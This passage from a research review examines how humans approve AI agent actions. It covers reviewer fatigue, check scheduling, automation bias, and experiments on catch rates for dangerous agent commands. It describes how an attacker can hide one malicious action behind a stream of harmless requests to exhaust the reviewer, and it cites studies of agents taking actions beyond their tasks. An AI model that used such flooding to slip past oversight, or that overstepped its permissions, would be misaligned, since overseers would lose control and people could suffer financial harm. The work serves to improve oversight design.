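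Bartolucci and Vivo also model how checking affects the queue. When they made risky drafts more common in a numerical example, checking took longer, the queue grew, and the threshold for checking rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, so drafts of moderate risk went through unread. Their inputs were not measured in an office, but the mechanism is plausible for approval prompts too. An agent that starts producing many doubtful requests may get less scrutiny for each of them.

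### When the reviewer gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue. A program, the guard, gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls her capacity. Each review beyond it lowers her reliability by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2:

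reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity).

If a reviewer has a capacity of 25, her reliability is 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches its floor at the 65th. From then on, she stops only one dangerous action in five.

Asking about everything is then no longer the safest policy, because reviewing harmless requests uses up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Suppose the 65th action is dangerous and the 64 before it are harmless. If the guard sends them all to the reviewer, she stops the dangerous one with probability 0.2. If the guard lets half of the harmless ones run automatically, the dangerous action becomes her 33rd review, and she stops it with probability 0.84. The guard might let the dangerous action run automatically too, but it would have to make that mistake more than 76% of the time for this policy to be worse than asking about everything.

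The effect depends on harmless requests coming before the dangerous one. If they all came after it, the extra prompts would waste time without reducing safety. A real guard usually can't arrange this order, because it can't predict which later request will be dangerous.

Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions by hand and tried different thresholds. Turan classed 83 of the actions as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, about twelve more. With a capacity of 10, 56% got through under the best policy and 69% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 22% and 39%.

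These results come from simulations with no human reviewers. Turan states that the shape of the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The percentages would also change in ordinary work, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. The risk labels are open to dispute too. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

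The assumed curve may well overstate how accurate reviewers are at the start. Under it, a fresh reviewer has perfect judgement and still catches about half of the dangerous actions after 50 prompts, ten times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If a reviewer starts with a low catch rate, fatigue can reduce it by less, and the main problem is the low starting rate.

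Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses a different curve, for people who share image-classification work with an AI. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and settles at 70%. If accuracy settled at 70%, sending everything to a person would do much less damage than in Turan's model. The warm-up would also put guards that ask very rarely at a disadvantage, since the reviewer might never reach her best. Like Turan, Zhang and colleagues simulated human performance, so neither curve is supported by data from people approving agent actions.

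Under Turan's model, the bookkeeper with twenty invoices every Friday should review them all, provided that she starts fresh each week, because twenty is below a capacity of 25. The model also doesn't justify removing approval gates from busier systems. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action still stopped 43% of the dangerous ones, compared with none if the system never asked.

An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until the stream reached about 100 actions. By about 250 actions, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time against either guard.

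*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an approval system that limits such floods. It allows three pending requests per user and six calls a minute per session, and it locks out a requester after three denials. These limits would slow Turan's attacker but not stop him. The reviewer has no reason to deny the harmless requests, so the lockout would never start, and at six calls a minute the attacker could send 50 of them in under nine minutes.

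### Where to put checks in a long task

An early mistake in a long task can spoil every later step, so the timing of checks matters as well as their number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem and look for the set of checks that lets a person and an agent finish the task correctly in the least time.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same cycle. They confirmed the result by comparing it with what they had asked for. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going back through the steps to find the first bad one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and the agent redid the work from that step onward.

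The model adds up the expected time for this cycle. Let *T*[*i*, *j*] be the expected time to finish if the person last confirmed step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly shortened notation, the main equation is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *C*(*j*) + *P*(*j* correct) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D*(*i* + 1 to *m*) + *F*(*m*) + *R*(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)].

*C*(*j*) is the time to confirm the result at step *j*. *P*(*j* correct) is the chance that the agent has made no mistake since step *i*, the product of its accuracies on the steps since then. *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end if the next check comes at the best possible place, and it is zero once the person has confirmed the last step. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first error could have happened. For each one, the person inspects the steps up to the error (*D*)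 and explains the fix (*F*), and the agent redoes the work from there (*R*). The last term is *V*(*m* − 1) because the task then continues from the last good step, and the agent may go wrong again.

If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of a 12-step image-editing task, and each step takes 10 seconds to redo, a single check at the end means redoing eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds. A check after step 4 means redoing only three, which takes 30 seconds. The extra check takes the person perhaps 10 seconds, which are wasted if the agent has made no mistake.

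The best number of checks falls quickly as the agent gets more accurate. In a simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent with 70% accuracy per step needed a check after almost every step. At 99%, the best schedule had a single check at the end, though the agent would still make at least one mistake in about 15% of such tasks.

They tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing.

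Intermediate checks helped mostly by catching early mistakes. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The timing comparison used pairs of tasks that each contained an error. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of ordinary runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. The average saving in real use would probably be smaller than 13.54%, and smaller still with a more reliable agent.

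In the model, the person also has perfect judgement, so once she confirms a step, everything before it counts as correct. But the eight people in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. A missed error would be worse under this model than under a single final check, because when something later looked wrong, the person would search only the steps after her last confirmation.

### Irreversible actions and absent reviewers

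Zhou and colleagues count only time, and they assume that the agent can repair any mistake by redoing steps. They leave irreversible harm, such as emails sent to the wrong person or permanently deleted files, to future work, and they suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Their schedules would be dangerous for payments. If an agent sent sixteen payments with 99% accuracy, the time-saving schedule might have the bookkeeper check only after the sixteenth, when any wrong payment had already left the account.

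Giving the payment step a very long redo time would fix only part of this. It would make a check just before the payment more worthwhile in the model, and that check could catch an earlier mistake, such as a wrong entry in the supplier records. But every check in the model happens after the step it covers has run, so none is an approval gate, and a mistake in the payment itself would still get through.

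*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when harm is irreversible, review cannot substitute for taking away the agent's ability to cause it. This is clearly right for review after the action. Review before the action can prevent harm, since a reviewer who rejects a fraudulent payment prevents the whole loss. But if reviewers catch few harmful actions, most of the danger remains.

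In the $50,000 example, the average loss with no gate is $50 per request. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful requests reduces it to $43.20. A hard limit of $5,000 per payment reduces it to $5, as long as the thief cannot send more payments. The limit would also block genuine payments above that amount. Sending all payments over the limit to the bookkeeper instead would bring back some of the risk, though she would have far fewer requests to read and could spend more time on each.

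A scheduled agent may request approval while the person is asleep, so a ten-second confirmation can hold up work for hours. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. They study clarifying questions and assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model doesn't cover rubber-stamping. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always best, because which question should be answered first depends on all the others waiting. On 864 synthetic cases, their scheduling method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

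They also found that an agent with other work to do can get better results by asking sooner, since it can do that work while it waits for an answer. The invoice agent could ask about a supplier's new bank details on Tuesday, when the email arrives, and prepare the other invoices while it waits. The bookkeeper would then have three days to phone the supplier before the payment was due.

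## Earlier research on people who check machines

In the models above, Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer has perfect judgement, and Zhou and colleagues treated every confirmed step as correct. Psychologists, doctors and browser makers were measuring how well people check long before AI agents existed, and their results support neither assumption. Reviewers often accept wrong advice, and they miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In a few settings, though, most people heeded a warning, and those cases are the most useful for designing an approval gate.

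### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

The bookkeeper makes a commission error if she approves a forged invoice because the agent labelled it "matches supplier record", although she has the supplier's old bank details on file. If the agent asks only about payments over $5,000 and she stops looking at the smaller ones, she makes an omission error when a series of false $400 invoices gets through. Requiring approval for some actions may therefore make people less watchful over the rest.

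*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested scores from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

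The product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time. But the bookkeeper would see the same order of events, a flawless start and then errors, if her agent paid invoices correctly for months before someone sent it a forged email.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites one in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. The figure counts only cases where the clinician had already reached the right answer, so it excludes clinicians who never formed their own view. The bookkeeper might do better if she wrote down what she expected to pay before opening the agent's list.

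Physicians can also resist bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians who saw a recommended treatment made the optimal choice 56.3% of the time. The recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time, so they must have rejected it often. They still did not do significantly better than physicians with no AI. They may have resisted because they had to choose a treatment themselves, whereas a person at an approval gate only has to accept or refuse what the agent proposes.

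In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that, in the clinical evidence, various measures can reduce the bias but none reliably removes it, and that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make it worse.

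*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists holding people accountable for their decisions as one of several measures, but only as a possible one. If instructions do so little, the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias probably won't achieve much on its own.

Making the check easier may be more promising. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the prompt showed the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side, the bookkeeper could compare them in a second or two. Finding the old number herself might take several minutes, and she has nineteen other invoices.

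### Hospital drug alerts

Doctors reject most of the advice they get from prescribing software, which seems at first to be the opposite of automation bias. The software warns a doctor when, for example, two drugs interact badly, and she can change the prescription or override the alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients.

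Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and classified only 28 of them (7.3%) as clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right more than nine times out of ten, but would have missed the 28 relevant alerts.

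Two studies had reviewers judge whether doctors' overrides of drug alerts were appropriate, and they got very different results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

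If those samples were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 19% of all interaction alerts and 55% of all kidney alerts. The rate of wrong overrides was almost three times as high for kidney alerts, although the overall override rates differed by 18 percentage points. The samples were probably not typical, since the 496 came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates. Even so, someone who knew only the override rates would have badly underestimated the difference in wrong overrides.

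The kidney study also found more overriding among doctors who saw more alerts. Doctors who saw 20 or fewer over three years had an average override rate of 70%, compared with 90.5% for those who saw more than 20. Approval fatigue could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that doctors who treat many people with kidney disease get the same alert repeatedly about a dose they have already considered.

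A doctor who overrides an alert and someone who accepts a wrong mammogram score both take the option that needs no further work. For the doctor, that option is keeping the prescription she has just written, and for someone supervising an agent, it is clicking "approve".

### Browser warnings that most people heeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether people click through almost any warning, as security researchers used to think. It covered 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to ordinary users. The browsers warned about sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites that steal passwords, and certificate errors, where the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site anyway.

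| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher rates of clicking through, including 55% to 80% for a Firefox certificate warning similar to the one in the table. The laboratory setting may explain part of the difference. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of participants clicked through overall, but only 36% of those using their own bank passwords did.

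The malware and phishing warnings, which people heeded, were nearly always right because the browsers showed them only for sites on a list that Google maintains, which has very few errors. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, usually because someone has set up a server badly. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a certificate warning. Many people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings may therefore have been right to do so, like the doctors who overrode irrelevant alerts, but the browser data cannot show how many.

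Repetition probably explains some of the gap between the two browsers. By default, Firefox stopped showing the warning for a site once the user had accepted its certificate, while Chrome showed it on every visit. If someone turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times, her clickthrough rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. Chrome users may also have paid less attention because they saw more warnings. Chrome also didn't allow people to bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap.

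Firefox's remembered exception is a fairly well-designed standing approval. It covers one certificate on one website, so Firefox asks again if the site presents a different faulty certificate. Under an equivalent rule, the invoice agent would ask the bookkeeper to approve a supplier's account once, then ask again if the account number changed. Users unticked the box that made the exception permanent 21.3% of the times they opened the Firefox dialog. They were more careful than users are often assumed to be, though they still usually left the default in place.

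Where the browser put the facts also mattered. Chrome stated the specific error in the main text of the warning, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. Firefox gave this information only in a later dialog or behind a link, and between 78% and 88% of users confirmed whatever the error was. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of warnings, and none of the Firefox users opened "Technical Details". If an approval prompt hides the history of a payment behind a link, the bookkeeper will probably never see it.

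Extra clicks did not seem to deter users. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as they have to. Other design changes do make a difference. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who took it rose from 37% to 62%.

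The timing data suggest fatigue, too. Users clicked through half of the warnings about the most common certificate error within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 seconds for two less common ones. However, the data combine many users, so they don't show that any one person became quicker.

### When the thing to find is rare

In many of the studies above, the machine was wrong fairly often, but a reviewer at an approval gate may see hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. Psychologists have studied a similar problem by asking people to search images for a target and varying how often it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, even though the images were no harder.

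Professionals have the same trouble. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that studies have found miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

One explanation is that people need more evidence before they object when problems are rare. If almost every bag is safe, a slightly odd shape is probably harmless, so the screener lets it pass. She raises fewer false alarms but misses more weapons. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in the threshold for responding.

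This gives a rough way to adjust results from approval experiments, such as the 45% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues found with a plain prompt. In a standard signal-detection model, the change from 7% to 30% misses corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would reduce the catch rate from 45% to about 14%, and the false rejection rate from 8.3% to about 1%. These numbers are only a guess, because reading a payment request differs from searching a picture, but a catch rate measured when half the requests are harmful is very likely higher than the rate in ordinary use.

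Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and recorded when their minds wandered. If mind wandering is the main cause, the bookkeeper's five-minute check on a Friday may be safer than approving an agent's actions all afternoon.

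The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven things that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets increased only when they inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people whether they were right, then returned to the normal rate. The bursts also caused more false alarms. The failure of forced slowness suggests that disabling an approval button for a few seconds may not help either.

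Planting one false invoice a month as a test probably wouldn't raise the bookkeeper's catch rate much, even if it measured the rate well. She would see about 13 harmful requests a year among 1,052, or 1.2%, which is still as rare as the targets in Wolfe's hardest condition. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

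A concentrated version might work better. The bookkeeper could start each Friday with ten practice invoices, half of them false, and see the answers before turning to the real ones. But she would then hold up more genuine payments, and in the earlier example wrong rejections already cost three times as much as her reading time.

Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward. If companies reward the person at an approval gate at all, most reward her for keeping work moving.

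### Explanations that increase agreement

A field experiment from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington suggests that when an agent explains why it wants to do something, the explanation may just make the user agree more, rather than help her spot a mistake. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 students to decide which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go on to the next round.

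Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: with no AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. GPT-4 recommended failing 28 of the entries, some on factual grounds, such as having no prototype, and others on matters of judgement, such as overall quality. The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including decisions made without seeing it.

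| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation itself. The rationale clearly added to the effect only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of judgement, and those were also the cases where people working alone disagreed with GPT-4 most. Experts were about as susceptible as students.

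The rationales increased agreement with GPT-4, but no version of the study found that they led to better choices than recommendations alone. The versions differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version that covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer revision in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, and the rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have passed.

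One possible reason is that people read the explanation when they should be checking the work. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered AI advice about a shift plan. With an explanation on the screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They said they liked the explanations, but they accepted no more or less of the advice and were no more confident in their decisions.

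Lane and colleagues' result may apply less directly to agents than it seems. An agent that asks for approval is recommending that something go ahead, which is closest to GPT-4 recommending a pass. In those cases the rationale didn't increase agreement, which was already high and had little room to rise. A risky agent action that looks wrong to the user may be more like the rejections based on judgement, where a fluent argument did change evaluators' minds. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automated reviewer sees for a similar reason. A human reviewer could get the same protection if the prompt showed her the facts first and the agent's argument only after she had made a provisional decision. Some of the MIT Solve evaluators suggested something similar in interviews.

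### Differences between warnings and agent approvals

A malware warning appears because a site is on a list of dangerous ones, so it is strong evidence of danger. An agent's approval prompt usually appears because the type of action, such as sending money or deleting files, could cause harm. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the prompt is a false alarm 99.9% of the time. The browser evidence suggests that people will take it no more seriously than a certificate warning. Requiring approval only when something had changed, such as a supplier's account number or the size of a payment, would produce fewer prompts and a smaller share of false alarms, but it would depend on software detecting the change.

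Agent approvals are also harder because the reviewer may lack the information needed to judge the action. The target in a mammogram or an X-ray of a suitcase is in the picture, so a more careful person can find it, but the evidence against an agent's action may be several steps back and absent from the approval prompt. Rewards, rest and practice would not help a reviewer see evidence that isn't on the screen. Hospital doctors also know their patients, so they can recognise an irrelevant alert, whereas someone who can't program has no such knowledge to apply to a shell command.

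All of these people were also judging current cases, such as mammograms already taken, rather than approving future ones. The closest example to a standing approval is Firefox's remembered exception, but Akhawe and Felt counted how often people granted it, not whether they ever reconsidered. Hospitals have rules that end some orders unless a doctor renews them, and those rules are a better comparison for scheduled agents than drug alerts are.

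Experiments on agents have the same laboratory problem as the early browser studies. Participants may approve too readily because nothing they own is at risk. They may also be more careful than usual if harmful requests are common or if they guess what the researchers are testing. The first error lowers the measured catch rate and the second raises it, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving an AI's actions and checking only whether the final result worked. With a scheduled payment, that check would come after the money had been sent.

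## Experiments on people approving agent actions

In an experiment, the researcher knows which requests are harmful and can count how many of them people reject. In studies from 2026, this catch rate ranges from about one in seven to about three in four. Differences in what people had to do, how often something was wrong and what the screen showed probably explain most of the range.

### One dangerous command per session

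The 13.6% catch rate in the cost calculations above comes from the largest of these experiments, which Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

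The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reported that only the classifier stopped 800 of the commands and only the testers stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
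| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

One argument for keeping a person involved is that she may catch what the software misses. Here, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary.

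A person might add more if she saw only the few actions the classifier was unsure about. Anthropic's testers answered ordinary prompts throughout the session, so their results don't show how well this would work.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who gets through 50 prompts in a session may have been clicking quickly from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous command appears would not fully solve this, because only long sessions can have a late one. In any case, fatigue cannot be the main problem, since testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early on.

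### How far to trust the tester study

The testers had nothing of their own to lose if an agent wiped the test environment, and some may have felt safe there, as participants in the early browser studies did. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably read more carefully.

Other parts of the design should have made the testers more careful than usual. They were professionals, they knew someone was evaluating them, and they could see the danger in the command itself, whereas a real attack might use one that looks harmless.

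Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and a low human catch rate supported its decision to make auto mode the default. The results are easier to trust because an outside vendor recorded the testers' choices and Anthropic published enough counts to build the table above. But the company does not list the commands or say who chose them. It also gives no false rejection rate for this study, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. The classifier probably did not get its catch rate that way, since its false rejection rate on real tool calls was low, but there is no such figure for the testers.

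These weaknesses cast more doubt on the exact rate at which people caught dangerous commands than on the finding that the classifier did better, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match it. The classifier was very probably the better reviewer for obviously dangerous commands that appeared in the middle of other work. The rate for people with something to lose could be far from 13.6%.

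### Showing where the data came from

Anthropic's testers could have spotted the danger by reading the command. Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) also studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier, such as a request to send an approved auditor a file that secretly contains raw invoice rows. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and gave each 12 requests to approve or deny, six harmful and six harmless, for 960 decisions in all. Twenty volunteers used each of four interfaces.

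The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact details of the call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction word for word, then showed the exact file and recipient beside the file's history. It also displayed a statement just above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The ledger did not label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare the statement with the restriction herself. She could open the recorded steps to check the statement.

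| Interface | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Harmless requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The catch rate was 45% with the plain prompt and 76% with the ledger, but the median time was twice as long with the ledger. People using the ledger rejected 37 more harmful requests and 7 more harmless ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

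The extra reading would cost more for each harmful action stopped where such actions are rare. If the same rates held when 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, reviewers using the ledger would stop roughly one more harmful action per 3,200 requests. Over those requests, they would also spend about 15 more hours reading and wrongly reject about 190 more harmless actions. At $60 an hour and $10 for each wrong rejection, stopping the additional harmful action would cost about $2,800, which is worth paying to prevent a $50,000 loss but not a $400 one.

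The benefit of the ledger over the log is much less certain. Both contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of connecting those facts. People approved 29 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 with the log. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it.

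A gap of ten decisions is small, and because different people used the two interfaces, a few unusually trusting participants could account for it. The average person in the log group approved about two of her six harmful requests. Replacing three average participants with three who approved all six would add about twelve approvals, more than the gap. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 76 people per interface, not 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and more if each person's decisions tend to resemble one another. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

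The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In ordinary use, monitoring software would have to work out each file's history, and if it missed a step, the screen would falsely reassure the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89%. When they let it block actions by itself, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. The cases differed from those in the human study, but the monitor may well stop more harm by blocking actions directly than by informing a person who then decides.

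The bookkeeper's forged bank details involve a single earlier step, Tuesday's email, so a ledger would have a reasonable chance of helping her.

### Faster checks and false confidence

Better displays can also make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The interface displays the agent's plan, every action, summaries and screenshots.

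In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them then got the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between designs, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but it can hide the step where the agent made a mistake, such as reading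 the wrong price.

The third study compared the original display with an improved checklist that linked to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each version. They were correct 72.9% of the time (35 of 48 judgements) with the original display and 77.1% of the time (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the original display and all 24 with the new one.

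When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 before. When they missed one, their confidence in the answer averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Each of these averages comes from only 11 or 13 judgements, and the interval for the time saving includes zero. Confidence may have risen because the checklist was based on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display put a green check mark beside that requirement.

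The participants were judging finished answers to questions, and their mistakes had no consequences. Still, the false confidence could do more damage with standing approvals than with single ones, because a reviewer who feels sure after a few green check marks may decide she no longer needs to look.

### Rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared approving each action with setting rules beforehand. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

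One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions that looked harmless and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

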